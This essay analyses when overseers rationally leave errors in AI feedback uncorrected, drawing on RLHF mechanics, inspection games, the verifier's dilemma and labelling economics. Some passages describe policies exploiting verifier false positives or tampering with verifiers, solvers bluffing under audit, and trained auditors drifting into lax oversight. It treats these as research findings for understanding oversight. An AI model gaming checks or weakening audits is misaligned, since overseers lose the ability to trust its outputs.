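# When overseers rationally leave known errors uncorrected in AI feedback signals

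## How feedback trains an AI model, and what leaving a known error means

Companies train AI models such as chatbots in two broad stages. A model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. The developer, meaning the organisation that commissions the training, then adjusts the model using judgements of its outputs. A person may mark one answer as better than another, or a program may mark an answer as right or wrong. These judgements make up the feedback signal. An overseer is any person, firm or AI model that produces or checks them.

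Overseers make mistakes and often know it. A firm might learn from a spot check that several thousand of its 100,000 labels are wrong, and still train on all of them. This can make financial sense if finding and fixing the bad labels would cost more than the damage they do. Leaving the errors can also benefit only the person responsible for checking, at the firm's expense.

### From a preference label to a trained model

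Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's preferences between outputs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. The developer first teaches the model to answer questions instead of continuing a text. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a separate reward model, which scores answers in place of people. Finally, the model in training, called the policy, writes many answers. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

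A formula connects the labels to the scores. In the usual version, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for statisticians, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) − r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. In one of their examples, the question was who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the labeller preferred that answer. If the labeller had clicked the wrong button, the same training would have raised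 the Zuma answer's score.

One reversed label among thousands changes the scores very little. If 10% of labels flip at random, a true lead of 2 points shrinks to about 1.4, so the better answer still scores higher, but by less. But if labellers consistently favour long answers, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, partly to stop it from learning to exploit such weaknesses.

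### Verifiers, debate and red-teaming

In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects each answer. The verifier might compare the answer with an answer key or run submitted code against tests. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, and a short script extracts the final number from its answer and returns a reward of 1 if the number is 77 and 0 otherwise.

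*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes how a widely used algorithm turns rewards into training weights. The policy writes a group of answers to one problem, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If the policy writes four answers and the verifier accepts one, the accepted answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Training applies these weights whether or not the verifier was correct.

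A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. For example, a text-matching script might reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi trace such errors to the answer key, the step that extracts the answer, the checking program or test suite, and cases where the policy can tamper with the verifier. Audits have found both kinds of error in verifiers now in use.

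On one reading of the evidence, whether the policy can exploit a verifier's errors matters more than how often the verifier errs. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the output is right. With random errors at rates of 5% false positives and 10% false negatives, a right answer earns 0.85 more reward on average than a wrong one, so training still pushes the policy toward right answers. An exploitable error is a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger. For example, some AI judges approve a response that is only a colon, and training reinforces that response once the policy happens to produce it.

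Some questions have no answer key and no person able to judge the answer directly. For these, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems argue in short turns while a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% but did not reliably help weaker AI judges.

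Red-teaming means attacking a system to learn where it fails. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) defines it as structured testing to identify flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled setting and with the developer's collaboration. The developer can turn the failures into new training data or safeguards.

### Finding, reporting and repairing

A wrong label or verdict stops doing harm only after someone finds, reports and repairs it. Financial auditors have long distinguished these steps. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, cites a 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach and reports it. The rates for each step multiply in the same way for feedback. If checkers find 60% of the errors and report 80% of those, and the developer repairs half of the reported errors, 24% of all errors get fixed.

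Under the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025), auditors must tell a company's managers about every misstatement they have found, apart from clearly trivial ones, and ask the managers to correct them, since auditors do not correct the accounts themselves. If the managers refuse, the auditors must find out why and consider those reasons when they judge the accounts as a whole.

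AI training divides the decisions in a similar way. The labeller decides how closely to read the two answers and whether to flag a doubtful one. The checker, an overseer who is rewarded for finding errors in someone else's work, decides whether to look for errors and whether to report them. The developer sets the pay for both and decides whether to relabel an item, drop it, rewrite a faulty test, retrain the model or do nothing. A finding can easily stall between the checker and the developer. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) relays a call for better communication between red teams and system owners so that findings lead to fixes.

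### What it means to know about an error

In the simplest case, a known error is a particular label that a reviewer has checked and found to be wrong. More often, the overseer knows only an estimated error rate. Someone checks 200 labels out of 10,000, finds 10 wrong, and infers that roughly 500 are wrong in all, without knowing which the others are. The Financial Reporting Council makes the same distinction between factual misstatements, about which there is no doubt, and projected misstatements, which an auditor estimates from a sample.

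Fixing an identified label means changing one entry in a file, while removing errors known only as a rate means searching all 10,000 items or discarding good labels along with bad ones. Buyers sometimes discard labels this way. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 in which a vendor delivers preference labels in weekly batches. The buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early ones for poor quality.

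An overseer can also choose not to check for errors. Economists call this rational ignorance when, as Clemson University's *The Theory of Rational Ignorance* explains, acquiring the information would cost more than the benefits it would bring. A developer that never samples its labels has no error rate to act on, though it may have good reason to expect errors. It knows about them only in a weak sense, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it chose not to check or never considered the question.

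### When a check pays

Take a checker who earns a reward only for errors caught. Checking an item is worth the trouble if

p × d × B > c

where p is the error rate, d is the detection rate (the chance that a check finds an error that is there), B is the checker's reward for a catch and c is the cost of a check. Let 5% of labels be wrong, let a check find 60% of the errors it meets, and let each check cost the checker $1 of time. With a reward of $20 per catch, a check brings in 0.05 × 0.6 × $20 = $0.60 on average. The checker skips it.

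Suppose each uncaught error costs the developer $50. The same check is then worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $50 = $1.50 to the developer, more than the $1 it costs. Checking all 10,000 labels would cost $10,000, catch 300 of the 500 errors and save the developer $15,000. But the checker would be paid only $6,000 for that work and lose $4,000, so it is rational for the checker to leave the errors alone, even though doing so is wasteful for the developer.

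Dividing c by p × d gives the cost of catching one error, here $33.33. Any reward between that and $50 leaves both sides better off, so in this example the developer could close the gap by paying more. The gap also depends on how common errors are. At a $20 reward, the checker starts checking once the error rate passes 8.3%, but the developer gains from checks above 3.3%. Below 3.3%, leaving the errors in is best for both. Factories have long used much the same ratio to decide whether to inspect incoming parts.

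The $1 is not far from real prices if a check amounts to a second opinion. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of a judgement from an AI model at less than a cent. At a cent per check, a detection rate of just 1% would let the checker break even on the $20 reward, before counting the time people lose on false alarms. Overseers therefore have much less excuse for leaving errors that an AI model can detect. AI checking does little for errors that the checking model shares with whatever produced the labels, and Lambert warns that AI feedback has low noise but high bias. Human checking can get cheaper too if someone else narrows the search. In a protocol from *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), one debater points to an alleged error and the judge inspects only that spot.

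Fixing an identified error is worthwhile only if L, the harm avoided, exceeds the cost of the repair. Correcting a label before training costs almost nothing, but repairing the error afterwards may mean paying for another training run. Expensive repairs also make searching for errors less worthwhile, since each error found saves the developer only L minus the repair cost. In the example, the $1 check is not worth buying if repairs cost more than $16.67 per error. By this calculation, a developer that does not intend to fix errors has no reason to check for them.

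L is the least certain number here. Charging $50 per error treats errors as separate, which is reasonable for random errors but badly wrong for an exploitable false positive that training spreads through the policy's outputs. Some of the harm may also fall on people outside the firm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that competing firms do not bear the full social cost of unverified AI output, so their verification budgets (the money, time or computation they set aside for checking) fall towards the minimum as their liability approaches zero. In the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), however, owners do not necessarily buy too little verification, and when firms share no common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would even raise welfare. Moving some spending from AI capacity to verification still helps in that model.

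### Rational, careless or in disagreement

"Rational" here means the best choice given what the chooser stands to gain and lose. Calling a choice rational does not imply approval, and the choice need not be good for anyone else. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who hands a task to an AI system and chooses how hard to verify the result. Much as in the checker's rule, the worker weighs the AI's error rate, the chance of detection and the value of a correction against the effort. In the paper's illustration, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution that employs them. Some workers then verify so little that the institution ends up worse off than it was without AI, although nobody in the model is biased or mistaken about the odds. Small differences in verification skill can determine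 whether a worker checks carefully or not at all.

The word "incentivized" needs more care when the checker is itself an AI model. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more probable. The model doesn't have to reason about its rewards to meet this definition.

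Inattention and incompetence can leave the same wrong labels as a deliberate choice not to check, but pay affects the three differently. A checker who skips work because the reward is too low will start checking once it rises far enough. An incompetent checker has a low detection rate at any reward and needs training or replacement. An inattentive checker misses errors that were already worth catching at the current reward. In practice, inattention is hard to distinguish from calculation because the developer sees the labels but not the effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a labeller who is sometimes fully engaged and otherwise picks at random, and who chooses the mix based on the pay offered. A random pick looks the same in the data whether the labeller chose to make less effort or lost concentration.

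Honest disagreement between labellers may not involve an error at all. The same paper notes that language tasks usually have no clearly correct label. Two careful people can disagree about which of two condolence letters is kinder, and a developer who overrules one of them is choosing what the model should be like. But the question about South Africa's president has a correct answer, so a label that rewards a wrong one is an error whatever the labeller's taste.

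## Theory of the checker: when a paid checker gains by not checking

A checker who skips a $1 check because it would bring in only $0.60 treats the error rate as fixed, but the rate can change with the amount of checking. Labellers who learn that nobody reads their work may take less care, and training pushes a policy towards whatever its overseers let through. Less checking can therefore lead to more errors, which make further checks more worthwhile. Economists studied this feedback loop for decades before it arose in chatbot training, mostly in cases of theft, tax evasion and fare dodging.

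### Deterrence and the pay of enforcers

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect more from it than from another use of their time. Write Y for the gain from the offence, k for the chance of conviction, f for the punishment in money terms and U for the satisfaction that a sum of money brings. The expected utility of offending is then

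k × U(Y − f) + (1 − k) × U(Y)

For offenders indifferent to risk, only the product k × f matters. A 1% chance of a $1,000 fine deters them as well as a 10% chance of a $100 fine, and it requires far fewer police. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy against such offenders combines a tiny chance of conviction with a very large punishment. Because catching people costs money, he also accepted that it is sensible to leave some offences unpunished.

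In Becker's model, police do whatever their budget pays for. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, dropped that assumption and asked what would make enforcers do the job. They proposed either paying enforcers well and monitoring them, so that they have something to lose, or giving them a share of the proceeds. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, examined a version of the second approach in which a private enforcer who secures a conviction keeps the whole fine, and one who fails pays the defendant's legal expenses.

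Landes and Posner objected that letting enforcers keep the fines would produce too much enforcement. On Becker's reasoning, a government sets the fine far above the harm so that it can spend less on catching people, but a large fine gives enforcers who keep it a reason to catch more of them. A developer could make the same mistake if it docked a labeller $500 for an error that does $50 of damage and passed the $500 to the checker. The checker would then gain from spending $400 worth of effort to find one such error.

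### The inspection game

In an inspection game, one party decides whether to obey a rule and another decides whether to check, each without knowing what the other will do. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyzes ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine for travelling without one is €60, and each check costs the operator €1. If every passenger pays, the operator saves money by not checking. But once it stops checking, passengers stop paying. Checking then becomes profitable, so the operator resumes it and passengers start buying tickets again.

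No combination of fixed choices is stable, so the equilibrium is mixed, meaning each side randomises at a rate that gives the other no reason to change. Passengers are indifferent between paying and dodging when the chance of a check times the €60 fine equals the €3 fare, so the operator checks 5% of them. The operator is indifferent between checking and not checking when the chance that a check catches a dodger times €60 equals the €1 cost of the check, so about 1.7% of passengers dodge. In general, the checking rate is the fare divided by the fine, and the dodging rate is the cost of a check divided by the fine.

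At these rates the fines should exactly cover the cost of the inspectors, but Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus reports that the frequency of checks was close to what the formula gives, and explains the shortfall partly by habitual dodgers learning to recognise inspectors and avoid them. A developer whose spot checks follow a pattern should similarly expect errors to gather where the checks don't reach.

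Suppose the operator doubles the fine to €120. Checks fall to 2.5% and dodging falls to about 0.8%. In the model, dodging falls because the operator collects the fine and so earns more from each dodger it catches, not because passengers fear a larger fine. If the fine went to the city and the operator got a flat €60 per catch, doubling the fine would halve the checks and leave dodging unchanged.

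In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) argues that analyses of law enforcement go wrong when they treat a rational opponent like the weather, a mistake he calls the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. A driver deciding whether to speed faces police who are also deciding whether to patrol. In the mixed equilibrium, a heavier penalty for speeding changes how often the police patrol but not how often drivers speed.

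### A solver and an auditor

Agarwal and colleagues brought the inspection game into AI training. Their solver–auditor game has a policy, the solver, which either behaves or misbehaves on each question, and a checker, the auditor, which either audits the answer or lets it pass. Misbehaving might mean bluffing when the honest course is to admit ignorance. Six quantities describe the rewards:

- r_A is the solver's reward when an audit clears its answer or nobody audits it.
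- r_M is the solver's reward when an audit exposes a bad answer. It is lower than r_A and usually a punishment.
- Ω (omega) is the extra benefit the solver gets from misbehaving, whether or not the auditor catches it. RLHF can create such a benefit by rewarding plausible answers over admissions of doubt.
- r_catch is the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer.
- r_fp is what the auditor pays for a false alarm. In this simple version it pays whenever it audits an answer that was good.
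- r_audit is the direct cost of an audit.

A solver that behaves always gets r_A. By misbehaving it gains Ω for certain, but loses r_A − r_M if the auditor looks. The two cancel out when

probability of an audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

The auditor's expected gain from an audit is r_catch times the chance that the answer is bad, minus r_fp times the chance that it is good, minus r_audit. That comes to zero when

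probability that the solver behaves = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

When r_catch = 10, r_audit = 1, r_fp = 0, Ω = 2 and r_A − r_M = 10, the solver behaves 9/10 = 90% of the time and the auditor checks 2/10 = 20% of the answers. Doubling the penalty gap, r_A − r_M, to 20 reduces auditing to 2/20 = 10%, but the solver still behaves 90% of the time.

The harsher penalty would deter the solver if the auditor kept checking 20% of answers. But if the solver always behaved, audits would cost money and find nothing, so the auditor cuts back until misbehaviour is worthwhile again. The solver settles at the rate of misbehaviour that makes the auditor indifferent between checking and not checking. The penalty doesn't change that rate because it doesn't affect the auditor's payoff, so 10% of answers are bad under either penalty. The developer halves its auditing costs, but the share of answers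 that are bad and unaudited rises from 8% to 9%.

The auditor's own rewards change the solver's behaviour. Raising the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer (r_catch) from 10 to 20 increases the solver's good behaviour from 90% to 95% and leaves auditing at 20%. Penalising the auditor 2 for each false alarm instead reduces good behaviour from 90% to 75%, because bad answers must then be more common for an audit to be worth the risk.

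With no charge for false alarms, the share of bad answers settles at r_audit/r_catch, the break-even error rate from the simple checker's rule. That rate was 8.3% for the checker paid $20 per catch. If the labellers respond to checking as the solver does, their error rate will also end up at about 8.3%. Paying $50 per catch would lower it to 3.3%.

The claim about penalties is less certain. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) found that Tsebelis's result holds only for some game structures. Becker cited two studies of serious crime across American states, which found fewer offences where punishment was more likely and where it was heavier. Comparisons between states can't isolate the effect of a penalty, but this pattern is hard to reconcile with the claim that penalties have no effect.

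The result also depends on the auditor deciding case by case. Avenhaus shows that an inspector who credibly announces a checking policy in advance can secure full compliance in a game where compliance is otherwise not an equilibrium. In the example above, if a developer guaranteed audits of 21% of answers, misbehaviour would always be a losing choice. The auditor would then find nothing and lose 1 on every audit, so somebody else would have to cover that loss.

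Agarwal and colleagues caution that the equilibrium is generally not a stable attractor. A solver and auditor who start near it need not move towards it, and training may be unable to reach it. Suppose each side adjusts its own probability in small steps, at the same speed, in whichever direction raises its reward. The solver starts by behaving 80% of the time and the auditor by checking 20%. Checking more raises the auditor's reward, so audits climb to 30% while good behaviour rises to 90%. Heavy auditing then pushes good behaviour up to 100%, by which time audits are already falling. Audits drop to 10%, misbehaving becomes rewarding again, and both probabilities drift back to where they began. Larger steps widen the cycle. The equilibrium values of 90% and 20% are then averages over a cycle, and a developer that measured its error rate when good behaviour peaked would find no errors.

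### The verifier's dilemma

Researchers on blockchains met an extreme form of the problem. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain without a central authority, and it relies on participants checking one another's work. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, state the difficulty, known as the verifier's dilemma, as a theorem. Suppose that

- a verifier can report only "success" or "fail",
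- honest work always passes verification, and
- verifying has some cost, however small.

In that case, no payment scheme has a pure-strategy equilibrium in which the party doing the work and the verifiers all act honestly. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, each party chooses one strategy with certainty, and none gains by changing its strategy alone.

If everyone is honest, each verifier checks the work and always reports "success". A verifier who reports "success" without checking collects the same pay and saves the cost of checking. Rewarding verifiers for catching cheats doesn't change this, because there are no cheats to catch. Larger penalties can reduce cheating but can't end it. Zhao and colleagues point to opML, a system for verifying AI computations on a blockchain, where the best available outcome is a mixed equilibrium with some constant rate of cheating.

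A checker can gain a lot by not checking. In *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020) modelled Ethereum when its participants, called miners, competed to add blocks of transactions and earned nothing for verifying other miners' blocks. With ten equal miners, a new block every 12 seconds and 3.18 seconds needed to verify one, a single miner who stops verifying raises its share of the rewards from 10% to 12.2% if all blocks are valid. Speeding up verification by running it on four processors cuts the gain by nearly half. The researchers judged the effect small at Ethereum's settings at the time, but expected it to grow with the size of the blocks.

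AI feedback only partly meets the theorem's conditions. Many checkers simply accept or reject an answer or confirm a label. Checking also takes resources, even when an AI model does it, though in the mixed equilibrium, a check that takes fewer resources means fewer errors.

The assumption that honest work always passes fits AI feedback poorly, because careful reviewers sometimes reject good answers and disagree about preference labels. This makes it a little easier to detect a checker who approves everything, since that checker stands out if honest checkers sometimes say "fail" for shared reasons. A developer can then pay checkers for informative agreement with each other, as in peer prediction. When every answer is plainly right, honest checkers approve everything too, so their reports look the same as those of a checker who didn't check.

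A bigger difference is that AI models make some mistakes even when they aren't cheating. No penalty deters a model from getting a sum wrong if it can't do the sum. The checker can therefore find errors even when the model has no motive to cheat, and it should check every item if the unavoidable error rate is above the break-even rate. Agarwal and colleagues find that with a noisy solver, which makes such errors, and suitable rewards, a pure equilibrium can exist in which the solver behaves and the auditor always audits. The dilemma therefore arises only once the model is good enough that its unavoidable error rate falls below the break-even rate. A checker with a break-even rate of 8.3% gains by checking a model that errs 20% of the time but loses by checking one that errs 2% of the time.

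### Paying people to check an AI that is almost always right

Many labellers now start from an AI suggestion that they can accept or correct, and the models making these suggestions are improving. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School use the term "human-AI contracting paradox" for the resulting problem that a firm must pay more to keep people looking for the AI's errors as those errors become rarer. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three ways a rational firm might respond. It may limit or delay its use of the better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because people stay alert when they work with it.

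People may defer to the AI even when they would do better themselves. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who either accepts the AI's answer or works out the problem, which takes effort. If the person would be right 90% of the time and the AI 85%, doing the work raises the chance of a right answer by five percentage points. If a right answer is worth $10 to them, that increase is worth $0.50, so they will accept the AI's answer if avoiding the work is worth more than $0.50 to them.

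In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved two general results about pay. In their model, an AI assistant is wrong with probability p. A worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs the worker c(e), and corrects a wrong suggestion with probability q(e). The final answer is therefore right with probability 1 − p × (1 − q(e)). The developer can't see the worker's effort, so it bases pay on which final answers are right. It can't make the worker pay money back.

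If pay is linear in the number of right answers and workers are indifferent to risk, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort is at least C/p, where p is the AI's error rate and C is a constant that depends on the level of effort. Halving the error rate doubles that minimum.

The required payment grows without limit as p approaches zero, even under more elaborate payment rules. Yin and colleagues show this for any scheme in which pay rises with accuracy, including thresholds, random spot checks, golden questions and comparison with other workers, and their result also covers workers who dislike risk. Their lower bound for this general case grows with the logarithm of 1/p, much more slowly than 1/p itself. When p falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the logarithm doubles while 1/p rises tenfold.

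A simple case makes the linear result concrete. Let q(e) = e, so that effort of 0.5 corrects half of the AI's mistakes, and let effort cost e²/2. A worker who receives a bonus R for each right answer chooses e to maximise

R × (1 − p + p × e) − e²/2

The worker's best choice of effort is e = p × R, where R is the bonus. Effort of 0.5 therefore requires a bonus of 5 when p = 0.1 and 50 when p = 0.01, although that effort costs the worker only 0.125 in the same units.

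Most of this money rewards the worker for answers that the AI got right unaided. A developer that knows what the AI suggested could pay only for corrections, which neither theorem covers. In the same example the worker's choice of effort is unchanged, since effort still raises expected pay by p × R, but the bill is very different:

| What earns the bonus | AI error rate | Bonus | Expected pay per item | Pay per corrected error |
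|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every right answer | 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 95 |
| Every right answer | 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 9,950 |
| Every correction | 10% | 5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Every correction | 1% | 50 | 0.25 | 50 |

Paying for corrections keeps the cost per item constant, but the cost per corrected error still rises as errors become scarce. No payment scheme can prevent this, because if one item in a hundred is wrong, someone still has to read about a hundred items to find each mistake. Paying for corrections also works less well for workers who dislike risk, since they would be reading hundreds of items for one large, uncertain bonus. The developer must also verify each claimed correction, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for preference labels, where a worker can nearly always argue that the other answer was better. Yin and colleagues use a related approach, sentinel tasks, in which the developer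 plants wrong suggestions at a rate it controls.

The result also depends on pay never going below zero. Suppose the developer could fine the worker 50 for each missed error. At p = 0.01 the worker would again choose effort of 0.5, and a fee of 0.375 per item would cover both the expected fines and the effort. But few people would accept those terms, and a developer would struggle to collect fines from a worker it has never met.

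These calculations assume that workers know p. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers who misjudge the AI's capability choose their effort. By the logic above, a worker who overestimates the AI will stop checking too early, and one who still distrusts it after an upgrade may keep checking longer than the pay justifies.

### Norms, reputation and repeated dealings

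Many people, such as auditors, editors and doctors, check carefully without a bonus because they have professional standards. A model that counts only money leaves these standards out, but they can be included as satisfaction worth v from doing the job properly, which lowers the cost of a check from c to c − v. If v exceeds c, the checker checks everything, whatever the error rate. Because this satisfaction comes from checking itself, it doesn't diminish as the AI improves, whereas a bonus for finding mistakes, or satisfaction from finding them, does.

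According to Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, professional norms alone can't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. This is a judgement about the size of v, which the theory can't determine. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and collaborators in which radiologists did not behave like free-riders. They gave an AI tool's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, although the tool alone outperformed about three-quarters of them.

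Reputation motivates checkers to the extent that they have something to lose. Suppose one missed error in ten later comes to light, and the checker then loses a job worth V more than the next best one. If 5% of labels are wrong and a check catches 60% of errors, a $1 check protects an expected 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.1 × V, so it is worth making if V is above about $333. V is usually that high for a salaried reviewer, but not for an anonymous worker who can open a new account tomorrow. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, V must be above about $3,333.

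When honest checkers miss 40% of errors, an employer does better to judge a worker on a long record than to fire them for a single miss. In Yin and colleagues' model with p = 0.01, a worker who handles 10,000 items will face about 100 AI errors. A worker who makes no effort leaves all 100 in place, while one who puts in effort of 0.5 leaves about 50, a difference that chance alone will seldom hide. A bonus of 0.2 per item, paid only if no more than 58 errors remain, would make effort of about 0.5 the worker's best choice. The linear scheme pays far more, at 50 per right answer.

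However, the developer must know the correct answer to all 10,000 items, and if it did, it would have little need for the worker. If it verifies a random 500, it expects to find 5 errors from the idle worker and 2.5 from the diligent one, which is too small a difference to base pay on. Repetition therefore makes careful work cheaper to reward only if the developer has a fairly large, independent source of correct answers.

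Long relationships can also give a checker a reason to check less. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* studies a single enforcer who earns a reward for each detection, and finds that intense monitoring may be impossible to arrange because the enforcer foresees that strong deterrence will reduce its income. In Landes and Posner's model, there are many competing enforcers, and each is too small to take this effect into account. A vendor that does all of a developer's checking and is paid for each error it reports is closer to the single enforcer. Every error it reports may help to train a policy that makes fewer errors, which would reduce the vendor's later income.

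### Checkers that are AI models

A fixed AI model checks every item a developer runs it on, because it doesn't get bored or weigh up its wages. The developer decides how much to check and pays for the computing time, so the theory of a paid checker who gains by not checking doesn't apply in this case.

A checker can also gain by not checking when the developer trains it. In the game that Agarwal and colleagues describe, the auditor loses r_audit each time an audit finds nothing, so training makes audits less likely. As the solver improves, a growing share of audits find nothing, and training pushes the auditor towards letting answers pass. Agarwal and colleagues warn that this could produce a system that appears safe but is under weaker oversight pressure, so they change the rewards during training.

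A trained checker may also be slow to resume auditing if the solver starts to misbehave, because it learns from the audits it carries out. If it audits 1% of answers and 2% of answers are bad, it audits a bad one about twice in every 10,000 answers. This gives it few examples from which to learn that auditing is worthwhile again. A human checker could be told that the solver had changed and start auditing more.

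Developers write an AI checker's reward, so they don't have to penalize it for effort, as they would in effect with a human checker. Setting both r_audit and r_fp to zero brings the solver's equilibrium rate of good behaviour to 100%. But without a penalty for false alarms, the checker has no incentive to avoid flagging every answer, so some penalty has to stay. With r_catch at 10, no audit penalty and a false-alarm penalty of 1, the solver behaves well 10/11 of the time, or about 91%. That is barely better than the 90% in the original example, where the checker was penalized for audits but not for false alarms.

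## Theory of the developer: when correcting data is a poor use of the budget

Even a developer with diligent checkers may leave errors in its data, because it could spend the money for correcting old labels on new ones instead. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) described this choice in *Get Another Label?*, when websites such as Mechanical Turk were making it easy to hire people for small labelling jobs. A new training example costs C_U + C_L, where C_U is the cost of obtaining the item and C_L is the cost of labelling it. A second label for an existing item costs only C_L. In *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) compared the two uses of the budget and found that buying new examples is often better than relabelling old ones.

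### What a noisy label is worth

Suppose a developer wants to learn whether people prefer answers that cite a source. It records +1 each time a labeller picks the answer with the citation and −1 otherwise. Let the average of error-free labels be m, a small positive number. With n labels, chance moves the measured average by about 1/√n, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about m√n.

Now let a share ε of the labels flip at random. The average falls to (1 − ε)m − εm = (1 − 2ε)m, while the chance variation stays at about 1/√n. To get the old ratio back, the developer must multiply the number of labels by

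1 / (1 − 2ε)²

The same factor appears in a general bound that Lin and colleagues use for the number of examples sufficient to learn a rule from noisy labels.

Checking all N labels perfectly raises their value from N(1 − 2ε)² clean labels to N, while each new example of the old quality adds (1 − 2ε)². Perfect checking therefore adds as much value as buying 1/(1 − 2ε)² − 1 new examples for each label checked, which is the most a check can be worth.

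| Labels flipped | Noisy labels equal to one clean label | Highest price worth paying for a perfect check, in new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 25 | 24 |

If a developer buys 100,000 labels at $1 each and 10% are flipped, they carry as much information as 64,000 clean labels. Checking them all perfectly at $5 each would cost $500,000 and yield 100,000 clean labels. Spending the same money on 500,000 more noisy labels would give the developer the equivalent of 384,000 clean ones. At these prices, correction is the better use of the money only when the error rate is above about 30%.

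Both purchases have diminishing returns. Six times as much information reduces chance variation by only about 60%, and the developer may get more from spending the $500,000 on computing time or a better starting model.

The rule applies only when the developer knows the error rate but not which labels are wrong, since reversing a label known to be wrong costs almost nothing. The rule also understates the damage from errors when clean labels would nearly always agree. For example, if 88% of people prefer the first of two answers and 10% of labels are flipped, estimating that 88% equally well takes about 2.3 times as many noisy labels as clean ones, not 1.6 times as the rule implies.

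### Relabelling with ordinary labellers

Developers can rarely buy perfect checks, so they often ask several ordinary labellers and take the majority label. If each labeller is right 90% of the time and they err independently, the majority of three is right 97.2% of the time. By the rule above, an item with a majority label carries 0.89 times as much information as a clean one, compared with 0.64 for an item with a single label. Tripling the labelling cost therefore yields 39% more information per item.

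If new items are free, the two extra labels should therefore go to new items. Labelling each item three times is worthwhile only when obtaining an item costs more than about four times as much as labelling it once. If labellers are right 70% of the time, it is worthwhile once obtaining an item costs about as much as labelling it. In RLHF, an item is a prompt and two answers. The model writes the answers, usually for much less than a human label costs. An item that requires an AI agent to work for hours on software may cost far more than its label.

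The value of relabelling also depends on the type of model. Lin and colleagues give the example of learning who counts as a senior citizen from people's ages. A program that looks for a single cut-off age will land near 65 even if many labels are wrong, but one that can set any number of cut-offs will fit some of them to the errors. In their simulations with 500 labels and labellers who were right 75% of the time, simple linear classifiers did best with one label per item, while decision trees, which are more flexible, gained from relabelling.

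Larger budgets favoured single labels even for the decision trees. Single labels overtook relabelling at a budget of around 60,000 when labellers were 75% accurate, and at around 4,000 when they were 55% accurate, because a handful of votes barely better than chance hardly improves a label. A language model is flexible enough to memorise errors, which favours relabelling, but its developer also has a large budget, which favours new data. We can't tell from the crossing points for small classifiers which effect is stronger.

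Later studies mostly fit this pattern. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) recommends labelling many examples once when examples are cheap and labellers are good enough. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added errors to a collection of handwritten digits and found that repeated labels became more valuable as the errors increased. In an *ActiveLab* (2023) test with only 1,500 unlabelled items to draw on, relabelling appeared vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong.

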